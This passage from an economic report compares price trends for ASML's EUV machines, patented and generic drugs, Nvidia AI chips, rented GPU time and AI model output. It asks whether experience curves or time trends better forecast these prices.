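| 2025 | 48 | €242 million | 52.8% |

The average price more than doubled in six years, without adjusting for inflation. High-NA machines, which made up two of the sales in 2024 and four in 2025, account for a little of this increase. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts their price at around €350 million each and that of a standard machine at €170 million to €200 million. Excluding the High-NA machines at €350 million each, the standard machines averaged about €182 million in 2024, which is within heise online's range, and €232 million in 2025, which is well above it.

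### The price of printing a wafer

A more expensive machine can cost less per wafer if it prints more wafers. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the current standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor. An ASML executive told investors that the faster model came with "a commensurate increase in the sales price", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

| Standard EUV machine | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
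|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | €182 million | €232 million | +27% |
| Wafers per hour | 160 | 220 | +37% |
| Price for each wafer per hour | €1.14 million | €1.05 million | −7% |

The price of a machine rose by about a quarter, while the price of its output fell slightly. The 7% figure may overstate that fall, because the table assumes that every standard machine ASML sold in 2024 was the slower model. If more than about a fifth of them were already the faster model, the price per unit of output rose. The averages also leave out what customers paid later to upgrade machines they already had.

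This is roughly what to expect from a seller that charges by output. A faster machine still saves floor space and staff, and ASML reports that the energy needed per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018. But an experience curve fitted to the price of EUV printing capacity in these two years would have shown almost no learning, although ASML's engineers had plainly learned a great deal.

The latest High-NA machine costs €350 million and prints 175 wafers an hour. That is €2 million for each wafer per hour of capacity, about 1.9 times as much as the standard machine. It is worth using only where one High-NA pass replaces several standard ones. Machine costs are nearly the same if it replaces two passes and over a third lower if it replaces three. These figures leave out the savings from using fewer masks and processing steps. ASML expects factories to begin using High-NA for mass production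 in 2027.

### Cost per transistor

Chip buyers care about transistors, not wafers. The economist Kenneth Flamm worked out how the two are connected. In a simplified form of the identity that Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, used,

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of silicon × area per transistor.

For decades, a new generation of lithography equipment arrived about every three years and made lines 30% narrower, which roughly halved the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The cost of processing a given area of good silicon stayed roughly constant, because factories moved to larger wafers and threw away fewer defective chips. The cost per transistor therefore halved every three years, or fell 21% a year. Measured prices fell faster. Quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and microprocessors dropped about 30% a year between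 1974 and 1995. Flamm mainly suspected that the gap came from the assumption that chips would double in size with each generation.

Even with expensive lithography, the cost per transistor falls as long as density rises faster than the cost of processing a given area of silicon. If density doubles every three years and processing cost rises 50% over the same period, the cost per transistor falls by about 9% a year. If processing cost also doubles, the cost per transistor stays the same.

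In a later paper, *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm estimated that the cost of making a transistor had historically fallen by 20 to 30% a year, and found evidence that the prices of memory chips, Intel processors and chips that outside factories make to order were falling more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates the end of the decline in cost per transistor to the 28-nanometre generation, which factories introduced in the early 2010s. Eben Upton, co-founder of the small-computer maker Raspberry Pi, which buys chips, said in 2019 that 28 nanometres had the lowest cost per transistor and would probably keep it for the foreseeable future.

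A slowdown in price declines can't by itself show whether costs have stopped falling, because prices also depend on markups. In slides on the website of the Japanese electronics association JEITA, Flamm multiplies the cost side of the identity by a markup to get the price. In another presentation, on the IMF's website, Flamm treats pass-through of about 1 as a sign of a fairly competitive electronics industry and notes that competition in DRAM has weakened. Flamm's price evidence is therefore consistent with a smaller fall in costs, less pass-through, or both.

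ASML's EUV prices can't have started the cost problem at 28 nanometres, because ASML shipped its first EUV machine for mass production only in 2018. The more likely cause is that the older light could no longer print the finest layers in one exposure. Factories had to expose the same layer two or more times, with extra masks and etching each time, so processing costs rose along with density. EUV partly solved this because it can print many of these layers in one exposure. ASML reports that cheaper EUV exposures led memory makers to use more of them in 2025.

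### How much of the price is monopoly

ASML's accounts give an upper limit on how much of its price is excess profit. In 2025 its gross margin was 52.8% of sales. Research took 14.4% and selling and administration 3.9%, which left an operating profit of 34.6%. If ASML had earned no operating profit, its prices would have been about 35% lower. A company with rivals would also need some profit, so the excess was smaller than that. The accounts can't show whether competition would also have forced ASML and its suppliers to cut their costs.

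Several facts suggest that harder physics explains most of the high price:

- The machine with the highest price and no rival earns ASML less, not more. High-NA sales lowered the company's gross margin in 2025.
- The company's margin was about the same in 2025 as in 2021, although the average EUV machine cost 61% more.
- ASML was already the only seller of EUV machines in 2019, when its margin was eight points lower.
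- ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, and the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT works with it on the optics. Part of what customers pay goes straight to these firms.

The difficulty of building EUV machines also helps explain ASML's monopoly. Nikon and Canon, which compete with ASML in older types of lithography, never brought one to market.

However, ASML's margins don't simply follow its costs. It attributed its wider margin in 2025 mainly to its newer standard EUV machines and to service and upgrades, so the newer, faster machines seem to have added more to revenue than to cost. If so, the cost per unit of output fell faster than the price, and ASML kept part of the difference. These figures don't separate EUV from ASML's other machines, so they don't show how large that part was.

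ASML's pricing power grew in 2026. In July, its executives signalled that they had room to raise prices (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*). *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a price rise as something the company rarely attempts and places it among wider increases for chip manufacturing, memory and packaging. According to *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026), ASML wanted to charge for advantages other than speed, and its largest customer, TSMC, was reportedly unhappy about it.

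ASML's gross margin rose from 51.6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 54.0% in the second quarter of 2026 and 57.5% in the third, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. ASML had been aiming for 56 to 60% by 2030. If costs were unchanged, the rise from 51.6% to 57.5% would mean 14% higher prices, though some of the rise may come from a different mix of machines and services. ASML was the only seller throughout, so the number of sellers can't explain why the margin jumped in 2026. The shortage is a better explanation. Whether the shortage changes the slope of ASML's prices, or only their level, depends on whether the margin keeps widening.

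### Why the machine's price matters less than its supply

Even a large price rise at ASML would add little to the cost of an AI chip. Suppose a factory runs a €232 million machine at full speed for 80% of the hours in a year and writes it off over five years. It makes about 7.7 million wafer passes in that time, so each pass costs about €30. For a wafer that needs 20 EUV passes, the machine cost is about €600. If ASML raised its price by 10%, the wafer would cost about €60 more, less than half a per cent of a $20,000 selling price. Real machines often run more slowly than their specification, but even at half the speed the increase would stay below 1%.

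Akimitsu concludes from the same kind of reasoning that the main threat from a sole supplier of a small input is losing the input, not paying a high price for it. A shortage can also do more harm than the supplier's price. In July, ASML planned to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years, or 69% in total, but in October it said its planned capacity would still fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. If chip factories cannot get enough machines, they cannot make enough chips, and every company with chips to sell can charge more. ASML's few billion euros of extra revenue would then be a small part of what the shortage costs AI labs.

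### Eroom's law

Drug research has become more expensive over time. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, after adjusting for inflation. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold, and it means the research cost per approved drug rose about 8% a year. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards.

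The article is relevant to anyone who forecasts with experience curves, because many of the inputs to drug research became much cheaper or better while the cost of a finished drug rose. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and chemists could make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules a year. A forecaster who followed the cost of the laboratory tools would have wrongly predicted that drugs would get cheaper.

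Scannell and colleagues offered four main explanations:

1. A new drug has to improve on the old ones, and the old ones include cheap copies of past successes. They compared this to a music business in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles.
2. Regulators raise their safety requirements after each failure and rarely lower them again.
3. Companies spent too freely, adding people and projects in order to be first.
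4. Companies put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which turned out to be a poor guide to what works in patients.

*Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 follow-up by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues, found that the number of drugs per billion dollars bottomed out around 2010 and then rose. The reasons they discussed include better genetic evidence about the causes of disease, which helps companies abandon weak candidates early, and more work on rare diseases. The measure counts every approval equally, so it can improve because companies develop drugs for smaller groups of patients. Still, the reversal shows that a trend can hold for 60 years and then end without anyone having forecast it.

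Eroom's law describes the cost of developing new drugs, not how the price of an existing drug changes.

### The price of one drug

Gilead's hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir went on sale in the US in December 2013 at a list price of $84,000 for a 12-week course. In 2014 Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated that a generic manufacturer could produce a course for $68 to $136. Even if Gilead's cost had dropped from the top of that range to the bottom, it would have saved only $68, or 0.08% of the list price. A monopolist facing straight-line demand would pass on half of that, so the patient's insurer would save $34. The price of a patented drug barely changes when production costs fall because the savings are so small relative to the price.

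Competition has a far larger effect, and it can begin before a patent expires. In December 2014 regulators approved a rival hepatitis C treatment from AbbVie, made of different molecules. Gilead told investors that the average US discount on its own hepatitis C drugs would rise from 22% in 2014 to 46% in 2015. Its receipts per $100 of list price would therefore fall from $78 to $54, or by 31%, while its patent was still in force.

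When the patent ends, any approved manufacturer can sell the same molecule. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published figures on how prices depend on the number of generic makers. It compared the price of the generics with the price of the original drug before any generic was on sale, using wholesale invoices and the prices that manufacturers report to the government.

| Generic makers | Price of the copies, from manufacturers' reports (original = 100) | Price of the copies, from wholesale invoices (original = 100) |
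|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 69 |
| 2 | 46 | 56 |
| 4 | 21 | 27 |
| 6 or more | under 5 | under 5 |

When a drug loses patent protection, a handful of new sellers can cut its price by 95%. On an experience curve with a learning rate of 20%, a fall that large would take more than 13 doublings of cumulative production.

The figures overstate the effect of generic competition on prices. The original drug's price leaves out rebates to insurers, so the real starting price was often lower. Drugs with large sales also attract more generic makers, so drugs with six makers differ from drugs with one in other ways too. Still, prices fall steeply as generic makers are added, and a single one lowers the price by only about a third. Buyers benefit most when there are enough sellers that none of them can keep the price high.

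### Two ways for a cost curve to mislead

Production costs are a large part of the price of an EUV machine. But a buyer who forecasts the price from ASML's costs will get it wrong, because the product keeps changing and ASML prices machines by their output. Suppose ASML learns to build the same printing capacity for 20% less. It might then sell a faster machine at a higher price, and the buyer would pay nearly as much per wafer as before.

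Production costs are a tiny part of a patented drug's price, so an experience curve could predict them perfectly and still be useless to the buyer. The price changes abruptly, and the curve can't predict when. To forecast it, the buyer needs to know when the patent ends, whether a rival has a drug for the same disease, and how many companies will make copies.

If costs stay the same, the gross margin is also the most that competition can take off a price. That is over 99% of the list price for sofosbuvir, but 57.5% for ASML in late 2026, and less in practice because somebody has to pay for research.

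AI chips are more like EUV machines than patented drugs. Their designers bring out a faster and more expensive model every year or two, can charge according to its speed, and depend on suppliers who can't expand quickly. Price-performance is therefore more useful to a buyer than price per chip, and the seller will probably keep some of the gain from each improvement while chips are scarce. But only ASML sells EUV machines, whereas a large AI company can buy chips from Nvidia's rivals or have its own designed, as Google does, which should make a wide margin harder to defend. Those rivals need the same factories, however, and their chips will not bring prices down much if TSMC lacks the capacity to make them.

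AI models that rivals can match look more like drugs than lithography machines. Most of the cost of a new model comes before the first sale, in research and training, and the price depends heavily on how many companies can offer something as good. Hepatitis C drugs are a better comparison than drugs with expired patents, because a rival lab can compete with a different model that does the same job. No patent stops other labs from building an equally capable model, so a lab's exclusivity may last months, while a drug's lasts years. A model whose maker publishes its weights, the numbers that define it, is closer to a generic drug, since any cloud provider can run the same model and compete on price.

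AI differs from patented drugs in that another pill costs almost nothing to make, while another answer from a model takes chip time. If a lab has a gross margin of 60%, competition alone can cut its price by 60% once. After that, the price can fall only as answers become cheaper to produce. By giving up a margin of 80 to 90%, a lab could match one year of the five- to tenfold price falls that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but it could not match a second year without lower production costs.

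## Have AI chips and rented computing followed a curve?

Buyers of new AI chips got about 49% more computing speed per dollar each year from 2023 to 2025. Either an experience curve with a 26% learning rate or a time trend would produce that rise. But the hourly price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose in 2026 to far above its level a year earlier.

### Speed per dollar

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. The researchers multiply each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it calculates with, so that a chip doesn't score higher just by doing less precise calculations. On a trend line fitted to the 12 quarterly figures, speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. In a record this short, the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. The trend line implies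 about 50% a year, but comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives a 2.5-fold rise, or about 40% a year.

The speed per dollar of AI chips grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more speed per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

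Almost all of the gain came from this change of generation. The H100's price-performance rose by only about 8% a year, partly because inflation lowered its price in constant dollars. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, gives 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, which raised the average.

Speed per dollar also rose about 49% a year over a longer period, the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and the GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so it gives 37 times as much speed per dollar. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, but the similar rates suggest that 2023 to 2025 was not unusual.

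These figures use the speeds on specification sheets, and performance on real work can improve at a different rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Buyers may therefore be getting more for their money than the 49% suggests. But chip prices leave out the cost of running the chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a longer series of the same kind, also excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

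### What lies between cost and price

Epoch AI's average uses prices for Nvidia's chips that include Nvidia's margin. Because most of the spending goes to Nvidia, changes in that margin could move the average even if the chips cost the same to make. The margins below come from Nvidia's published results (2025, 2026), and the forecast comes from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

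| Quarter ending | Nvidia's gross margin | Price as a multiple of direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 74.6% | 3.9 |
| July 2025 | 72.4% | 3.6 |
| October 2025 | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| July 2026 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% | 3.4–3.6 |

Between October 2024 and October 2026, Nvidia's prices stayed close to four times its direct costs, with no sign that it widened its margin much as the shortage of computing grew worse in 2026. This ratio covers everything Nvidia sells, including networking equipment, so the margin on any one chip could still have changed.

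The forecast fall in margin comes from higher memory prices. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that memory prices had risen more than expected and would go higher in 2027. She expected the margin to settle at 72–73% in the fiscal year ending January 2028, once price increases took effect.

These figures imply how much of the extra cost Nvidia plans to pass on. On $100 of sales at October's margin, its direct costs are $25.20. If the margin falls to 71.5% at unchanged prices, those costs have risen to $28.50. To raise the margin to 72.5%, Nvidia would have to charge about $103.60. That is $3.60 more to cover $3.30 of extra cost, close to the dollar-for-dollar pass-through that Sangani found at petrol stations. If memory keeps getting more expensive, Nvidia will have to raise the price further to keep that margin. Either way, the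 same chip will cost more in 2027 than in 2026, which neither an experience curve nor a time trend would forecast.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, with a plausible range of 60% to 67% for the later figure. Newer chips have much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than double the H200's 141, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The four largest AI chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

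TSMC's processors and packaging together account for about 28%. The table shows how a 10% price rise would affect the price of a chip whose components cost a quarter of what the buyer pays.

| Input that gets 10% more expensive | Rise in component cost | Chip price if the seller adds only the extra dollars | Chip price if the seller keeps its percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.3% | +1.6% | +6.3% |
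| TSMC's processors and packaging | 2.8% | +0.7% | +2.8% |

Both kinds of price rise matter much less to a chip buyer if Nvidia passes on only the extra dollars.

Component spending also gives a rough check on whether costs fell as fast as prices. By the figures behind Epoch AI's estimate, buyers got 3.1 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2024, while component spending rose 2.4-fold. The component cost of a unit of computing therefore fell by about 24%, while its price fell by 48%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that sellers' margins shrank a good deal and that price-performance overstates how quickly chips became cheaper to make, but Nvidia's accounts show a much smaller fall in margins. Part of the gap is probably because the researchers count components when factories use them and chips when customers buy them, and because the two datasets cover different designers.

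### Google's and Amazon's chips as a gauge

A large buyer can avoid paying Nvidia's margin by having its own chips made. In the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated the speed per dollar of three chips as follows, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Chip | Speed per dollar | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | What customers pay |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | What Amazon pays its manufacturing partners |
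| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | What Google pays its manufacturing partners |

For the same peak speed, Google pays about 60% less for its own chip than a customer pays for a GB300, and Amazon pays about 47% less for its own. These figures exclude the cost of designing the chips and writing software for them.

The savings are also smaller than Nvidia's margin alone would suggest. Assuming a margin of 74%, the GB300 would score about 9 if Nvidia sold it at its direct cost, well ahead of both rivals. Nvidia therefore seems to make computing speed more cheaply than Google or Amazon can buy it. Part of the difference is the margin that Google's and Amazon's partners charge, and the v6e is an older design that Google was already buying in 2024. Still, judging by this gauge, competition from such chips could push Nvidia's prices down a long way, but probably not all the way to its costs.

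The mix of prices has distorted the 49% only slightly so far, because the v6e and Trainium2 made up about 5% of spending and 11% of computing in the last quarter of 2025. That could change quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If chips counted at cost take a larger share of spending, average price-performance will rise even if no seller cuts a price.

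### What renters paid in 2026

Until late 2025, companies that rent out chips had more than customers wanted and competed on price. The one-year contract price of an H100 stopped falling in October 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that by March 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

Later figures come from several sources that measure different things. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. EconoTimes covered two H100 measures in October, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices for November without naming the index. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 is a Blackwell chip.

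| Date | What the figure measures | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | – | – |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | – | – |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn platform | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | – | – |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median advertised rate | $3.53 | – | – |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied price | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

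These rows do not form one series. The completed-rental index was 4.6% higher on 16 October than 30 days earlier, so it was at about $2.62 in mid-September. Nine days before that, Ornn's price was 25% higher. Ornn's price had been $2.69 a month before that and moved between the mid-$2 range and over $3 within 30 days, so the date matters as well as the source. For the H200 and B200, a change of index could explain part of the apparent 40 to 50% jump between September and November.

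Advertised rates are the least reliable guide to what customers pay. The median advertised rate in October, based on 36 listings from 34 providers, was 29% above the completed-rental index, which gives more weight to large deals and limits the effect of outliers. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually keep the same price for on-demand chips, which customers rent without a contract, for long periods even as the share of chips in use changes. Their posted prices then jump, often after contract prices have already moved. Most computing is rented under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices.

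However, prices rose by every measure. Even the completed-rental figure of $2.74 is about 60% above the contract price a year earlier, although the two cover different kinds of rental.

### Why an old chip can rent for more

An old chip normally loses value because newer chips do the same work for less. Suppose a job takes three hours on an H100 or one hour on a Blackwell chip that rents for $6 an hour. A customer with access to both would pay at most $2 an hour for the H100. If a shortage pushes the Blackwell rent up to $9, the customer would pay up to $3 for the same H100. If no Blackwell chips are available, the most the customer would pay depends only on what the work is worth to them.

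Something like this happened in 2026, when, according to 정, companies that could not get enough Blackwell chips, or chips from the next generation, Rubin, turned to the H100. By the spring, SemiAnalysis had found that customers had already booked all new capacity due before August or September. AI labs also renewed the leases on their old chips, so few came back onto the market. Server makers made the shortage worse by raising their prices far more than their component costs had risen. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

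When the rental price of an H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, the revenue from a fully used chip rose from about $14,900 to about $20,600 a year. The owner had already paid for the chip, so the extra $5,700 is almost entirely capacity rent.

A rental price would be an imperfect measure of chip costs even without a shortage, because it also covers the building, power, cooling and staff. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If server costs halved and other costs stayed the same, the total cost would fall by only 30%.

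### Fitting both models

A forecaster who wants to fit an experience curve to AI chips also needs to know how fast production has grown. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, so does cumulative production. With price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, the exponent of the curve is

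b = ln(1.49) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.435

and the learning rate is

1 − 2^(−0.435) = 26%.

That is an ordinary figure, close to the 25% that BCG found for semiconductors in 1966.

While production grows 2.5-fold a year, the two models give the same forecast. If growth slows to 1.5-fold, the experience curve gives

1.5^0.435 = 1.19-fold a year,

while the time trend still gives 1.49-fold. After five years, a dollar buys 2.4 times as much speed on the experience curve and 7.3 times as much on the time trend.

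The learning rate depends on uncertain inputs, so the table varies the growth of price-performance within Epoch AI's interval. Its last row uses the 3.3-fold annual growth in the total stock of AI computing since 2022 reported in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Past growth of computing | Past growth of price-performance | Learning rate | Gain in 5 years if computing grows 1.5-fold a year: experience curve | Same, time trend |
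|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold | 26% | 2.4-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 1.36-fold | 21% | 2.0-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 1.66-fold | 32% | 3.1-fold | 12.6-fold |
| 3.3-fold | 1.49-fold | 21% | 2.0-fold | 7.3-fold |

In every row, the choice of model makes a larger difference than the choice of learning rate.

The 2.4-fold figure assumes that growth in cumulative production slows at once. If growth in yearly sales dropped immediately to 1.5-fold, growth in cumulative production would take a few years to slow to that rate, because each new year's sales would still be large compared with everything sold before. Cumulative production would grow 1.9-fold in the first year and about 1.55-fold in the fifth. The experience curve would then give a 3.0-fold gain over the five years, still well under half the time trend's figure.

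The result also depends on counting computing power rather than chips. The price per chip has risen with each generation, as the P100 and GB300 show, so a curve fitted to the price and number of chips would have a negative learning rate.

Measuring production in computing power creates a separate problem, because computing sold equals spending multiplied by speed per dollar, so price-performance is part of the measure. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year and price-performance grew 1.49-fold, spending grew about 1.68-fold. The spending in Epoch AI's data rose 1.63-fold between 2024 and 2025. Suppose that production does nothing to lower costs, that engineers raise speed per dollar by 49% a year regardless, and that buyers spend 68% more each year because AI is becoming more useful. Computing sold would still grow 2.5-fold a year, and a fitted curve would still show a learning rate of 26%. This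 is Nordhaus's false learning rate, and AI chips are especially prone to it.

In the slowdown, the amount of computing sold would grow 1.5-fold a year. Under the time trend, each dollar would buy 1.49 times as much computing each year, so spending on chips would stay almost flat. Under the experience curve, spending would have to rise about 26% a year to buy the same growth in computing.

### Why three years of data cannot choose

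Growth in computing sold changed once, between 2023 and 2024, which allows a rough test of the experience curve. Epoch AI estimates that computing sold grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. With an exponent of 0.435, sixfold growth in cumulative production should have more than doubled price-performance in a year. Instead, price-performance hardly changed in 2023, then doubled yearly after growth slowed.

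This is only weak evidence against the experience curve. Cumulative production probably grew less than sixfold, because it includes earlier chips. Chip designers also need years to turn experience into a new product, so lessons from the 2023 boom could only have reached buyers in a later generation. The time trend also did badly, since it would have forecast 49% in both periods. The timing of Blackwell's arrival explains the pattern better than either model.

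For choosing a model, the three years count as one large step, from the H100's generation to Blackwell, rather than 12 separate observations. Another step began in August 2026, when Nvidia started shipping Rubin. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports $20 billion of Rubin sales in its first quarter. Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, so the 49% doesn't include Rubin.

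Nvidia's figures for Rubin are hard to turn into a price. The company told investors that customers spend about $40 billion on its equipment for each gigawatt of Rubin capacity, up from $25 billion for Blackwell. It also claimed 30 times Blackwell's output per megawatt and a 35-fold fall in cost per token. Paying 1.6 times as much per megawatt for 30 times the output would cut the equipment cost per token about 19-fold, so the 35-fold claim must be based on a different comparison. Sellers also choose workloads that suit a new system. Specification sheets will probably show a much smaller gain.

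If AI chips are only as noisy as the least noisy of the four electronics products in Lafond and colleagues' data (σ = 0.23), a five-year forecast from 2.75 years of data has a typical error of a factor of 2.4 in either direction, according to their formula. The time trend forecasts a 7.3-fold gain, so the range is about 3 to 17. The experience curve forecasts a 2.4-fold gain, just below that range. Five years after a slowdown, it might therefore still be unclear which model was right.

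### What would separate the two models

As with other products, a sharp slowdown in sales would be the most informative event. A slowdown in one generation of chips would not be enough, because the next generation is already in development when sales turn down.

There is no sign of such a slowdown. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that the company then raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. In August, Nvidia had said that its suppliers could support growth of at most 70%, though customers' plans pointed to a doubling. Part of the growth will come from higher prices, so the amount of computing sold may grow more slowly than revenue.

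A fall in margins would lower prices without being evidence for either model. A drop in Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would look like 1.7 years of progress at 49% a year. To separate changes in margin from changes in cost, researchers would need to track the component cost of each unit of computing alongside its price, as Epoch AI's component estimates begin to do.

New sellers are the most likely cause of such a fall. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and EconoTimes reports that the investment bank Evercore ISI expects those sales to reach $75 billion in 2027. Google could charge about 2.5 times its cost for a v6e TPU and still match the speed per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. If outside customers pay close to that, Google will take a share of Nvidia's profits, but the price of computing will stay about the same. A price well below that would mean competition had started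 to narrow the gap between price and cost.

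## Is the fall in the price of AI output an experience curve?

The price of AI output has fallen much faster than the price of the chips that produce it. Chip speed per dollar rose about 49% a year, while the price of matching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and on some measures far more. Most of that gap comes from research that lets a smaller model match a larger one. An ordinary experience curve can't easily explain the gap. Over the same period, the cost of using the best available model rose.

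### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

In March 2025 Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and recorded the lowest price at which any later model matched each score. The table gives prices per million tokens, averaged over three input tokens for every output token. The yearly rates come from the study's trend lines, so they differ slightly from rates calculated from the first and last prices.

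| Score to match | First price | Last price | Time between | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval (programming) | $3.25 | $0.12 | 18 months | 9-fold |
| GPT-3 on MMLU (general knowledge) | $60 | $0.07 | 34 months | 12-fold |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | 900-fold |

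The 900-fold figure is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell 63-fold in that time, and the yearly rate assumes it would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI itself cautions that the fastest declines are the most recent and may not last. Microsoft's Phi 4, a small model, set the last price in three of the four rows.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on the starting date. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that the price fell tenfold each year, from $60 in November 2021, when GPT-3 opened to the public, to $0.06 three years later. But Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, dates GPT-3's $60 price to June 2020, which makes the same thousandfold fall about 4.8-fold a year.

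A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's tokens by their price to get the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, which gave their lower range of 5- to 10-fold. Epoch AI had checked for the same problem and found that the two measures fell at similar rates, according to a quotation on the blog Simian Words. The largest gap was 200-fold a year for the cost of a test against 400-fold for the price of a token. Epoch AI nonetheless conceded in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that its 2025 study "isn't ideal evidence", because it left out reasoning models and because developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The group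 now puts the trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold.

Even with one method, the rate at which prices fall depends on the score being held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, but that of the lowest band only 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a high score is usually large and expensive, and smaller models catch up within months. Low scores have been cheap for years, so the easiest savings have already been made. If the price of a given score falls quickly at first and slowly later, a forecast fitted to the early years will be far too low. Suppose a task costs $10 and its price falls tenfold in each of the first two years, then 1.7-fold in each of the next three. It ends up at about 2 cents, but a forecast that assumed a tenfold fall every year would put it at a hundredth of a cent.

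Du found much slower price declines than either group. Du sorted 60 list prices into three tiers and fitted a trend to each. Prices fell by about 47% a year for economy models, 36% for mid-priced models and 18% for flagships. The fits are loose, and time explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. More importantly, the tiers group models by price, not capability. Phi 4 matched GPT-4's science score at less than a three-hundredth of the price, but neither trend captures that fall because the two models are in different tiers. Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship in one place and as a mid-priced model in another. The study is best read as a record of what sellers charge for their current economy, mid-priced and flagship models.

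### Using open models to remove the seller's margin

Gundlach and colleagues used open models, whose weights anyone can download, to separate falling costs from shrinking margins. Competition between hosts should push the price of such a model close to the cost of running it. They took the cheapest host for each open model and measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. They then divided that rate by the yearly gain from cheaper hardware to isolate algorithmic progress. Finally, they estimated the contribution of competition by dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open models.

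| Fall in price per year | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithmic progress | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
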